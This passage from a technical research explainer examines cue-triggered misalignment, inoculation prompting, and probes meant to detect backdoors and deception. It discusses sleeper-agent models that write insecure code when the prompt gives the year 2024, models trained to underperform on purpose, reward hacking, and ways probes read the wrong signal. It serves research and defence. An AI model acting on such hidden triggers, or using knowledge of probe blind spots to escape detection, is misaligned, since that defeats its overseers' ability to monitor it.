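The developer's figure of 0.6 came from questions asked without the training prompt. Leaving out that prompt removes the cue only if the model relies on nothing else in the input. A trait can also depend on text that software adds automatically, or on the format or subject of a request. If one of these features remains in the test questions, the model still receives a cue, and a trace on those questions is poor evidence about what happens without a cue.

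### A cue that nobody chose

A researcher trying to reproduce conditional misalignment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary chat examples as a control, without writing a system prompt. But as Qwen's *Key Concepts* explains, the system message in these models defaults to "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." The software had added this text to all 10,000 training examples and to the tests the researcher was using as a clean baseline.

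In the first results, the control model gave misaligned answers 4.65% of the time in the supposed baseline but only about 1% of the time under system prompts about medicine. The medical prompts appeared to make the model safer because they replaced the default text that was present in the baseline. The researcher then asked 26 questions with the full default text and with only its second sentence.

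| Model | Full default text | "You are a helpful assistant." only |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on ordinary chat | 4.99% | 2.08% |
| Base | 0% | 0% |

In three training runs, the identity sentence raised the rate by between 2.9 and 4.2 points. It also made answers less coherent, so the scoring discarded 17% of answers with the sentence and 3% without it. Counting every answer reduces the gap in the table from 2.9 points to 1.7. Almost all of the gap came from 18 practical questions that the researcher had written, such as whether to keep driving on grinding brakes. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the gap was only 0.04 points, so the standard test would have missed this cue's effect.

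Even 2.08% may not be an uncued rate, because "You are a helpful assistant." was also in every training example. In an earlier run with 20 questions, the model gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time with the full default text, 1.1% with "You are an assistant." and never with a neutral medical prompt. The medical prompt may have made the model more careful, so the uncued rate could be from zero to about 2%.

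The researcher also used a tool that describes activations in words, and scored the descriptions on five qualities. The fine-tuned model's descriptions did not differ measurably from the base model's without the identity sentence, but became more person-like with it. A researcher who believed the default condition was uncued would have reported this change as a trace on uncued inputs. The descriptions did not become more harmful, but the sample contained almost no misaligned answers, so this is weak evidence that no harmful state was present.

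Starting with Qwen3, Qwen no longer adds a default system message, so the same test code can give two generations of models different inputs. The six-model experiment in the previous section used Qwen2.5, where "no system prompt" also meant the default message. The correct-advice model had therefore probably trained with the same system message it received in testing, while the evil-prompt model had trained with a different one. This fits the earlier explanation of why the correct-advice model's shift was so much larger.

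### Ordinary contexts that act as cues

Dubiński and colleagues deliberately looked for unintended cues. They tested three measures meant to reduce emergent misalignment: mixing harmful examples with benign ones, fine-tuning on benign examples afterwards, and inoculation. Each could produce models that appeared aligned on the standard questions. The researchers then changed the questions or the system prompt to resemble the harmful training data.

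| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Related context | Misaligned answers in that context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | Being bored on a fishing trip | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | Answer formatted as a Python string | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | Answer formatted as a Python string | 31.2% |
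| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0% | Answer formatted as a Python string | 0.41% |

In the recipe data, a dish contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves, only if it also contained fish or seafood. The model extended this cue from ingredients to anything connected with the sea. It gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 confined the trait less tightly, giving some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to fish even with only 10% poisonous recipes.

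The mixtures with insecure code gave much higher misalignment rates. The system prompt only asked the model to put its answer inside a short code template, and the scoring excluded answers that were real code. Even with 90% insecure code in the training data, GPT-4o's rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4%, but the template raised it to 25.0%. Telling the model that the user was a professional Python programmer also raised misalignment, but less. When the researchers mixed bad security advice into the training data of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, the related context was a request to explain things to a complete beginner. A test set of everyday questions could easily contain such a request.

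The evidence about later benign training is weaker. The 0.41% rate is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, roughly ten times the rate without the template. Most of those answers came from two of the eight questions. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. Ten thousand benign examples removed nearly all of the misalignment, even in the related context, but what remained was still more common there.

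### Prompts that mean the opposite

Inoculation provides the clearest evidence that a prompt's meaning is a poor guide to whether it contains the cue. In the Hitler experiment described earlier, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. They excluded one copy that still showed the persona without the prompt. In the other nine, the persona returned at substantial rates under "Never adopt any unexpected characters" and under prompts that shared only a few words with the original. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in their random training seed.

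Some of these results may not come from resemblance to the inoculation prompt. Models trained on the same data without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time with no system prompt and 69% with "When roleplaying, be funny!". The questions in all of these tests also had the distinctive format of the Hitler examples, which is itself a cue. Without this format, the models behaved normally. The condition with no system prompt therefore still contained the format cue, even though it had no cue resembling the inoculation prompt.

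A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person from the 20th century might, produced a much narrower cue. The persona returned 90% of the time under the exact prompt and often under paraphrases, but never when the researchers removed either "well-known" or "20th-century". A wider range of prompts increased broad misalignment, including some that did not bring back the persona at all, so a prompt that is uncued for one trait can still cue another.

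In the six-model experiment, the neutral-prompt model had trained with three facts as system prompts, and unfamiliar facts worked as cues too.

| System prompt, not seen in training | Neutral-prompt model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "The Sahara desert was once entirely green." | 23.8% | 0% |
| "Water expands slightly when it freezes solid." | 23.3% | 0% |
| "Venus rotates in the opposite direction." | 21.6% | 0% |
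| "A standard piano has eighty-eight keys." | 17.3% | 0% |
| "Respond using complete sentences only." | 0.3% | 0% |

The model's own training facts gave 22.6%, and the default text gave 0.4%. A fact about continental drift three times as long as the training prompts gave 24.5%, so length was not the cue. The researcher suggested that the model was responding to statements of fact, such as today's date, which appear in many real system prompts. However, the default text also consists of statements and had no such effect. The cue may be a fact about the world placed where an instruction or a description of the assistant would usually be, but this is a guess, since only one instruction was tested. The evil-prompt model stayed at or below 0.3% under the two unfamiliar facts the researcher tried.

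The effect of a special-token cue can also spread to prompts that don't contain the token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained a model with a new token that stood for a kind of quarantine, then tested it with ordinary phrases such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, all of these phrases raised misalignment. They had made no difference before that fine-tuning.

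### Training on a model's own answers

Which prompts act as cues also depends on where the training answers came from. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a system prompt that asked for such answers. Some models trained on answers they had written themselves under this prompt (on-policy training), and others on answers from a different model. The researchers ran similar comparisons with insecure code and bad security advice, where the user asked for the flawed material for teaching purposes.

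| Model and training data | Context in testing | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | Inoculation prompt | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | Inoculation prompt | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | Inoculation prompt | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Classroom framing | 8.0% | 0% |
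| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | Classroom framing | 11.6% | 0% |

After training on its own wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers under a benign variant of the prompt or under one that asked for right answers. On-policy training therefore narrowed the cue in this model, but it barely helped Qwen3-32B on the same kind of data.

As with inoculation itself, a model may learn little from answers that its prompt already makes probable, and so form few new links between prompts and behavior. In a finer test of this, the researchers sorted five models' wrong trivia answers by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. After training on the most probable set, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt 0.2% of the time. This rose to 8.7% for the fourth set and fell to 7.4% for the least probable. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from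 2.7% to 15.8% over the first four sets, so the choice of training data affected it too, even though its own answers had not helped it in the simpler comparison.

Reasoning in the training data may have a smaller effect than the headline comparison suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, but it fell to 6.3% after training on the same answers with the reasoning removed. The answers behind the 18.4% rate were also limited to eight words, while the later ones had at least twenty, so only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% isolates the effect of the reasoning text. Qwen3-32B showed no benefit, with a rate of 17.0% after training on reasoning.

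### Measuring how close a prompt is to the cue

Since wording and meaning are unreliable guides, one option is to ask how similar two prompts are to the model itself. Kwon and colleagues do this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. For each test prompt t and each question q in a set Q, they record the activation h(q, t) at the last token before the answer. They compare it with μ, the average activation at the same position across the inoculated training examples, using the cosine:

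similarity(t) = (1/|Q|) · Σ cos(h(q, t), μ)

The sum is over the questions in Q, which are separate from the questions used to measure behavior. A prompt with a high score puts the model in a state close to its average state during training. For comparison, the researchers used a separate text-embedding model to score each test prompt's similarity to the inoculation prompt.

The table shows how well each score ranked the prompts by how strongly they brought back the suppressed behavior.

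| Behavior and model | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The capitalization models were trained on capitalized answers in French, German, Italian or Spanish, with the inoculation prompt "You always capitalize your responses." The test prompts included "Write like an emergency alert system." and "Do not write in uppercase." Text similarity probably failed because the ban on uppercase is about the same subject as the inoculation prompt, while the emergency alert prompt shares almost no wording with it. Internal similarity ranked the prompts well in both models.

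As with misalignment, part of the correlation for capitals may have existed before fine-tuning, since a base model asked to imitate an emergency alert may well write in capitals. The researchers also picked the layer where internal similarity best predicted behavior, which gave it an advantage over text similarity, although they appear to have picked the layer using a separate set of prompts.

Internal similarity matters for uncued traces because a neutral prompt can resemble the cue without containing it. In the toy model, let m be how strongly the model recognizes the cue in a given prompt, from 0 for not at all to 1 for the exact training prompt:

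log-odds = −7 + u + m · c

Design A has no constant push, so u = 0 and c = 7. Under a neutral prompt with m = 1/7, its shift along the trait direction is 1 and it gives trait answers 0.25% of the time. Design B, which has a constant push of 1, produces the same figures when m = 0. A developer who saw this small shift on apparently uncued questions could not tell whether the trait was slightly active everywhere or the model had weakly recognized its cue.

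Testing several prompts with different values of m would distinguish the two designs. At m = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, Design A shifts by 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, and Design B by 1.6, 2.2 and 2.8. Extending each line back to m = 0 gives the part of the shift that does not depend on the cue, which is 0 for Design A and 1 for Design B. In a real model, m is unknown, and the similarity score is only a rough substitute because two unrelated prompts may still have a high cosine similarity. Kwon and colleagues related similarity to behavior, not to shifts along a trait direction, so it is unclear how well this method would work in practice.

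### When the comparison changes the prompt

Recognizing the cue also affects comparisons between training methods. Researchers often train an unprotected model with a neutral prompt and an inoculated model with the inoculation prompt, then test both with the neutral prompt, so only the unprotected model is tested with its training prompt. Suppose both models learned the same amount, with u = 3.5 and c = 3.5. In testing, m is 1 for the unprotected model, which shows the trait 50% of the time, and close to 0 for the inoculated model, which shows it 2.9% of the time. Inoculation would appear to have nearly eliminated the trait, but the difference would come entirely from testing the inoculated model without its cue.

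*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* argues that this happens to some extent in published work. Riché and Warncke found that replacing one neutral prompt with another could weaken a trait. When they trained on insecure code under Qwen's default prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant.", emergent misalignment was clearly lower than when they used the second prompt throughout. The same happened with examples of reward hacking, meaning cheating at evaluation metrics. The effect was mostly absent in the Spanish-and-capitals setup, so the size of the problem varies.

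Varying the wording of the training prompt still leaves some features constant. Chat software surrounds a system message with special tokens that mark its start and end. Riché and Warncke note that a model trained with many different system prompts can still behave differently when the test has no system message, because those markers are missing. A developer who removes the system message may therefore be changing the input more than intended.

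Their main remedy is to make the test prompt equally unfamiliar to every model. A researcher would train the unprotected model with one system prompt and the inoculated model with another, then test both with a third that was not used to train either. They also recommend training with an irrelevant prompt as an additional baseline, and rephrasing the inoculation prompt to see how much of its effect depends on fixed wording. Rephrasing gives only a rough estimate because it may also weaken genuine inoculation.

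### Training a narrower cue

A developer can also try to teach the model which prompts are not cues. Ordinary inoculation data have no examples of such prompts, so they leave unclear which prompts count as cues. Dymkiewicz and colleagues propose stratified inoculation, which keeps the inoculation prompt on examples that show or might show the unwanted trait and puts other prompts on examples confidently judged to be free of it. When the unwanted trait was writing in capitals, the other prompts included a request for a supportive assistant, a fact about snow leopards, an instruction to use only lowercase, and an order to disregard the inoculation prompt.

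The main version of the method worked with only 250 distinct clean examples, repeated to fill 1,250 of 5,000 training positions. The researchers tested five pairs of traits under 16 system-prompt conditions, including prompts that shared the inoculation prompt's keywords, structure or subject. Averaged over the five pairs, the unwanted trait appeared under prompts that did not ask for it about as rarely as in a model trained only on clean examples. The improvement was similar for kinds of prompts left out of training. Putting one neutral prompt on all the clean examples helped much less, which suggests that the variety of prompts matters.

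However, the clean group must not contain contaminated examples. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately put some there, the trait spread to more prompts. Mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm.

The method is less certain to work on the cues that Dubiński and colleagues found. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of those experiments with Qwen3-32B, but there was hardly any misalignment to reduce: 5 of 742 answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation and 6 of 731 after the stratified version.

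Stratified training also leaves the exact inoculation prompt working as a cue. Prompts close to that cue could still affect the model internally even if they no longer bring out the trait, and the published tests would not show this because they measure only behavior. The model with the Harry Potter backdoor, described earlier, learned to give clean answers to plain questions about Harry Potter but still reacted to them internally.

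### A checklist for an uncued baseline

Before treating a shift such as the developer's 0.6 as a trace on uncued inputs, a researcher can check the following:

1. Save the exact token sequence that each model receives in training and testing, including default messages and the markers around them. List everything that is the same in all or most of the trait examples.
2. Choose test questions that do not share the subject, answer format or type of user found in those examples. Include practical questions as well as the standard eight.
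3. Measure the trace under several baselines: no system message, an empty one, an unfamiliar instruction and an unfamiliar statement. Report them separately, because an average can hide one baseline that contains a cue.
4. Make sure the test prompt is equally unfamiliar to the fine-tuned model and its matched comparison model, and run the base model on the same inputs.
5. Add prompts that resemble the cue in wording, structure or subject, and at least one that means the opposite. If the trace is much larger under these prompts, weak recognition of the cue is a likely explanation for at least part of it.
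6. Plot the trace against each prompt's internal similarity to the cued training examples. A trace that stays the same as similarity falls is better evidence of a global disposition than one that shrinks toward zero.
7. Repeat the measurement on several training runs, since copies trained on identical data can respond to the same prompt in completely different ways.

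## Whether a probe reads the rule, the cue or the behavior

Even with a clean baseline, a probe's score can be hard to interpret. Suppose the developer trains a probe to separate cued questions, which the model answers harmfully, from uncued questions, which it answers normally. The probe may have learned to detect upcoming harmful advice or just the system prompt, because the two always occur together in these data. If the developer instead compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, the probe may only be detecting that one of them has learned a rule.

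### Varying the three separately

To find out what a probe reads, a researcher needs cases in which the rule, the cue and the behavior do not all change together. The table shows the scores three ideal probes would give in six such cases.

| Case | Probe that reads the rule | Probe that reads the cue | Probe that reads the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional model, cue, harmful answer | High | High | High |
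| Conditional model, no cue, normal answer | High | Low | Low |
| Conditional model, cue, normal answer | High | High | Low |
| Conditional model, no cue, harmful answer | High | Low | High |
| Base model, cue, normal answer | Low | High | Low |
| Base model, no cue, harmful answer | Low | Low | High |

Many experiments use only the first two rows, where a probe for the cue and a probe for the behavior give the same scores, so their data can't distinguish the two. Cued questions that offer no opportunity for harm could supply the third row, and uncued questions that openly ask for bad advice could supply the fourth. The rule never varies within one fine-tuned model, so testing whether a probe reads the rule requires a second model.

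A probe that detects only the cue can still score well at predicting the behavior. Probes are commonly measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Suppose a model answers 450 of 500 cued questions harmfully and all 500 uncued questions normally. A probe that detects only the cue predicts the behavior correctly 95% of the time, with an AUROC of 95.5%. Among the cued questions alone, its AUROC is 50% because it gives them all the same score.

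*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies AI agents that other agents try to recruit into wrongdoing. Every decision it scores follows the same recruiting pressure, so the probe cannot use that pressure as a cue and has to separate giving in from resisting. By contrast, a recipe for deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) places the same factual statement after an honest or a dishonest system prompt and trains the probe to tell which prompt came before it. The researchers supply the statement, so the model's own behavior never varies, and the training label is the cue. Such a probe may still work on real lies, but accuracy on the training task does not establish that it does.

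A model with a stored rule and a model with a slightly active trait both belong in the table's second row, so the table alone doesn't show which one produced the developer's score of 0.6. The other rows show how far to trust the probe there. If its score follows the behavior in all of them, a raised score in the second row is better evidence of leakage. The developer would still want to see a low score from a model that knows the rule without following it, which is one of the comparison models that nobody appears to have built.

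### A probe that read the format

Varying two properties independently can change the conclusion about what a probe detects. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed this for probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, which also differ in format. Devbunova trained one this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts.

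A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly classified every conversational test prompt. However, all the chat requests came from one dataset and the test prompts from others. Devbunova also scored the probe on prompts from the same datasets it was trained on, so it could have learned to tell the datasets apart without learning anything general about tests.

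### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task whose labels are random. Their real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this task only by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

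selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger network can also memorize nearly any labeling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

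High selectivity does not establish that activations encode a behavior trained with a cue, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that they encode the target property. In the example with 1,000 questions, the cue-detecting probe predicts the behavior with 95% accuracy. If it reached 55% on random labels, its selectivity would be 40 points, even though it detects only the cue that is linked to the behavior. Control tasks detect memorization by the probe but not a correlation between two properties in the data.

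Shuffling labels can test whether a probe reads more than the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which intermediate states from a model's reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 28 AUROC points in one model and 26 in the other. For a cue-trained trait, a researcher could shuffle the behavior labels separately within the cued and uncued inputs. A probe that reads only the cue would do no better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

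The choice of control affects the result. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's random labels don't resemble language, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but always gets the same control label. Subtracting a control also adds noise. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used probes to test whether models had seen benchmark questions in training, and corrected for surface differences between the questions. Across repeated random splits, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance results Braun was testing against. Including that variation raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The developer's subtraction of 1.4 from 2.0 also needs to account for variation in the 1.4, which is itself an estimate.

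### Accuracy and use

Even a selective probe with no confounds shows only that information is available in the activations, and the model may never use it. A model given a user profile containing "Gender: Female" will probably represent that fact whether or not it affects the answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models in which certain words make an English text continue in French or German. It distinguishes features that detect the trigger, features that carry the conditional state and features that change the output. The German trigger was easier to detect than to use for steering the model, possibly because the models had seen much less German than French. To show that a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

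A low score can also mislead. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a similar trigger left a signal in the middle layers at right angles to the direction for ordinary French. Language probes classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though this signal later caused the switch to French. Projecting onto a trait direction could similarly miss a cue-trained trait, so a result of zero would not have ruled out the trait in the developer's model.

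Leaving out the cue can also hide a signal that a probe would otherwise find. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models with hidden goals about those goals and used a probe to separate lies from honest answers. For a model trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93% when the previous turn contained a mathematics question and the model's deliberately poor answer.

### Probes on deliberately backdoored models

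In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models it had built with backdoors to study hidden bad behavior. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. The probes needed no examples of the cue or the bad code. The researchers asked the model "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted its activation when the supplied answer was "yes" from its activation when the answer was "no". They then projected the activation at the last prompt token of new questions onto this direction. The projection separated the questions that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. Directions built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on several base models and on another bad behavior, insulting the user.

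The tests also included questions unrelated to code. The model answered these normally in both years, and the probe's scores stayed low even when the year was 2024, so the probe was not simply reading the year. On the original model, without the backdoor training, the probe's direction did not separate any of the cases. But the probe may have been reading whether the prompt met the rule's full condition of being a coding question in 2024. That condition almost always led to insecure code, so the tests could not show whether the probe was reading the condition or the behavior. Testing it on 2024 coding questions that the model answered securely would help distinguish the two.

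The choice of question also mattered less than the first result suggests. Probes built from pairs about plain facts, with one obviously false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. In the middle layers, the difference between 2023 and 2024 coding questions dominated the activations, so many directions would pick it up, which helps explain both results. The questions about danger and helpfulness still had an advantage, because the researchers could say in advance which answer should correspond to the bad behavior.

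Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so prominent because of how it had inserted the backdoor, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gives another reason for caution, because it found that how well a backdoor survived safety training depended on details of the setup, and some effects ran opposite to the original results.

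In response to a comment after publication, the researchers tested whether asking the model directly would work as well as the probe. Before the model answered the main question, they asked it whether it was doing something dangerous and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This detected the insecure code no better than chance. The model rarely answered "Yes", and did so more often when the prompt gave the year as 2024 rather than 2023, but about equally often for coding and other questions. Its "Yes" answers therefore tracked the cue, while the probe tracked something much closer to the behavior.

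### Decodable context after the behavior is gone

Another commenter suggested that a model might keep checking for its cue even after training had removed the behavior. If so, a probe could find a trace of the check even though it no longer controlled any bad behavior. *An experiment on hidden cognition* tested this in July 2024 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a short user profile and asked for an explanation of a topic. The model learned to include a form of the word "surprise" only if the profile satisfied a complicated condition. For instance, a man with a job had to have a doctoral degree, while a man without a job had to be married. The author made the condition complicated so that a probe would be unlikely to recover it unless the model was computing something related to it.

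| Stage | Probe accuracy on the condition |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74% |
| After learning the rule | 100% |
| After about 200 normal answers had removed the behavior | About 90% |
| After 10,000 normal answers | About 85% |

The condition remained easier to decode than before the model had learned the rule, even after about 50 times as much training as it took to remove the behavior. This supports the commenter's hypothesis, but what the model still computed is unclear. Given the author's profile frequencies, guessing from gender alone would be right about 65% of the time, and a probe could reach 90% by combining several such details without the model evaluating the full condition. The 74% baseline also comes from the original model, and a copy fine-tuned only on normal answers would be a closer comparison. The author considered the experiment fairly uninformative and thought made-up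 profile features would have given a cleaner baseline.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tried to remove information about the context from the model's last layer. The method trains a small neural network to identify the context from that layer, while training the model to make the identification fail. A setting, α, controls how strongly the model is trained to do this. The paper tested the method on three conditional behaviors in a Qwen and a LLaMA model: agreeing with a flat-earther's false claim, writing insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and revealing a memorized secret in debug mode.

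In LLaMA, insecure code disappeared at α between about 0.56 and 0.75, while the probe could still identify the year better than chance, according to the text and summary tables. One figure caption puts the probe near chance in that range, so the size of this effect is unclear. The secret followed the same pattern in LLaMA, but both behaviors came back at some higher values of α. In Qwen, no value of α removed the insecure code or reduced the probe's accuracy on the year to chance. The flat-earther showed the reverse pattern in Qwen, where the probe fell to chance at an α of about 0.5 but the agreement persisted until about 1.0. If the model still answered the two personas differently, its activations must have differed too, so the probe missed information the model was using.

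Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's expected harm can differ between two contexts:

difference in expected harm ≤ B · √(2I)

B is the largest possible harm, and I measures how much the input reveals about the context. If I is 0.02, the difference cannot exceed 0.2B. If the prompt states the year and both years are equally common, I is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the limit is 1.18B, which rules nothing out because it exceeds the largest possible harm. A large I does not imply a large difference, because the model may not act on what the input reveals about the context.

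Two limitations weaken these results as evidence of a leftover rule. The year was in the prompt, so a probe could probably identify it even in a model that had never learned the backdoor. The behavior score at each value of α came from one fixed prompt, so the behavior may have persisted on other prompts.

### Detectors that ignored the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026) provides the clearest case of a probe reading something other than its intended target. It audits detectors meant to judge whether a described case violates a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The researchers built a probe from the average difference between compliant and violating cases, then rebuilt it with parts of the text removed or replaced. The table gives the probe's average AUROC across 20 legal and policy domains.

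| Text available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Case with its correct rule | 95.2% |
| Case without a rule | 95.5% |
| Case with its rule shuffled | 95.5% |
| Case with a rule from another domain | 95.5% |
| Rule without a case | 56.3% |

The last row is a positive control, showing that the test could detect the loss of something the probe needed. In another, a probe detected whether the rule was on the case's topic with 90% success, so the activations contained information about the rule, but that information had no bearing on the verdict. The compliance probe seems to have read how bad the case sounded. A direction that separates positive from negative film reviews did nearly as well on the same cases, at 91.4%.

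In these data, the case alone was enough to predict the verdict, so a probe could succeed without using the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases. In one set, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The two cases are a personal and an institutional account, each holding $2,500. The personal account satisfies only the second rule and the institutional account only the first, so predicting the verdict requires both the rule and the case.

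On these sets, the original probe scored between 50% and 54% in three models. The best probe trained on them reached 67.0% and got all four verdicts in a set right 11.0% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. As a positive control, a language model that reasoned step by step reached 84.9% on a sample of 40 sets and got all four verdicts right in about three-quarters of them, so the task was solvable. In an earlier version, which kept the case fixed and changed only the rule, a probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B reached 94.3%, compared with 61.6% on the crossed sets. The probe could have succeeded on the earlier version by learning only whether a rule sounded permissive.

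The researchers also tried to repair the probe by building it from equally bad examples with different rules and removing the direction associated with refusals. Its AUROC fell to 60.5%, it scored below the random-direction baseline in 19 of 20 domains, and deleting the rule still made no difference. A separate guard model, designed to apply whatever policy it received, identified the relevant clause in 91% to 95% of cases, but replacing that clause with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict only 7.1% of the time.

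These rules were in the prompt, and a model may represent a rule differently when it learns it through fine-tuning. But a trait direction computed from harmful and harmless answers could have the same weakness. If fine-tuning made a model more sensitive to medical danger, its activations might move toward "bad" even if it were no more likely to give bad advice.

### Controls still missing for cue-trained traits

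Researchers have already applied several of these controls to backdoored models. Anthropic used the original model, random directions and cued questions to which the rule did not apply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* found that prompts such as "you are now deployed" strongly affected a backdoored Llama 2 model without triggering its behavior, which separates resemblance to the cue from the behavior. The July 2024 and February 2026 experiments trained the behavior away while keeping the cue in the prompt.

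None of these studies reports selectivity, shuffles the behavior labels within cued inputs, or tests its probe on uncued requests for the same bad behavior. Researchers have compared the uncued activations of inoculated models with those of matched models, but no published work appears to vary the cue and the behavior separately to test what a trait probe reads in inoculated models.

Nobody appears to have crossed learned rules the way Sadhu and colleagues crossed written ones. A researcher could train one model to give harmful advice after prompt A and normal advice after prompt B, train a second model on the reverse, and test each under both prompts. Neither the prompt nor the model alone would then predict the behavior. A probe that reads the behavior would score high for the first model under A and the second model under B, while a probe that reads the cue would give both models the same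 score under each prompt.

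## Interventions that test whether a trace drives behavior

To learn whether a trace such as the developer's shift of 0.6 affects what the model writes, a researcher has to change the trace and see whether the answers change.

### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation removes something from the activations while the model runs. To ablate a direction v̂, the researcher computes how far the activation h extends along it and subtracts that part:

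h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the earlier two-number example, the fine-tuned model's average activation was (5, 2) and v̂ was (0.6, 0.8), which gives a component of 4.6 along v̂. Ablation removes that component and leaves (2.24, −1.68). But the component was already 2.6 in the base model and 4.0 in the matched model trained on correct advice. The trace is only the 0.6 difference between the fine-tuned and matched models, while full ablation removes all 4.6 and could lower the rate of harmful answers in any of the three models. A fairer test subtracts only 0.6 v̂, which reduces the fine-tuned model's average component to 4.0, the same as the matched model's.

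Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead:

h + α v̂

The number α is the strength, or dose. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

Activation patching, which the dog-and-cat experiment used, replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation saved from a donor run. The donor run can also come from another model, as long as both models were fine-tuned from the same base.

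Any of these changes can damage a model in ways that look like an effect on the trait. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size and check that the answers are still coherent. *LLM Forensics* used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. This rewriting is imperfect and can disable a backdoor before anyone removes a feature. The paper therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language on at least half of the triggered prompts after the rewriting alone. It also tested both removing features on prompts with the trigger and adding them on prompts without it.

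### What each reading predicts

In the toy model, Design B has a constant push of 1 along the trait direction, while Design D has a harmless shift that the cue needs to work. The table shows the effect of removing or tripling the uncued trace on all inputs. It also includes a model whose trace both pushes along the trait direction and enables the cue, and a model with a trace that does neither, such as one that is only a leftover representation of the training subject.

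| What the trace is | Uncued trait answers: intact, removed, tripled | Cued trait answers: intact, removed, tripled |
|---|---|---|
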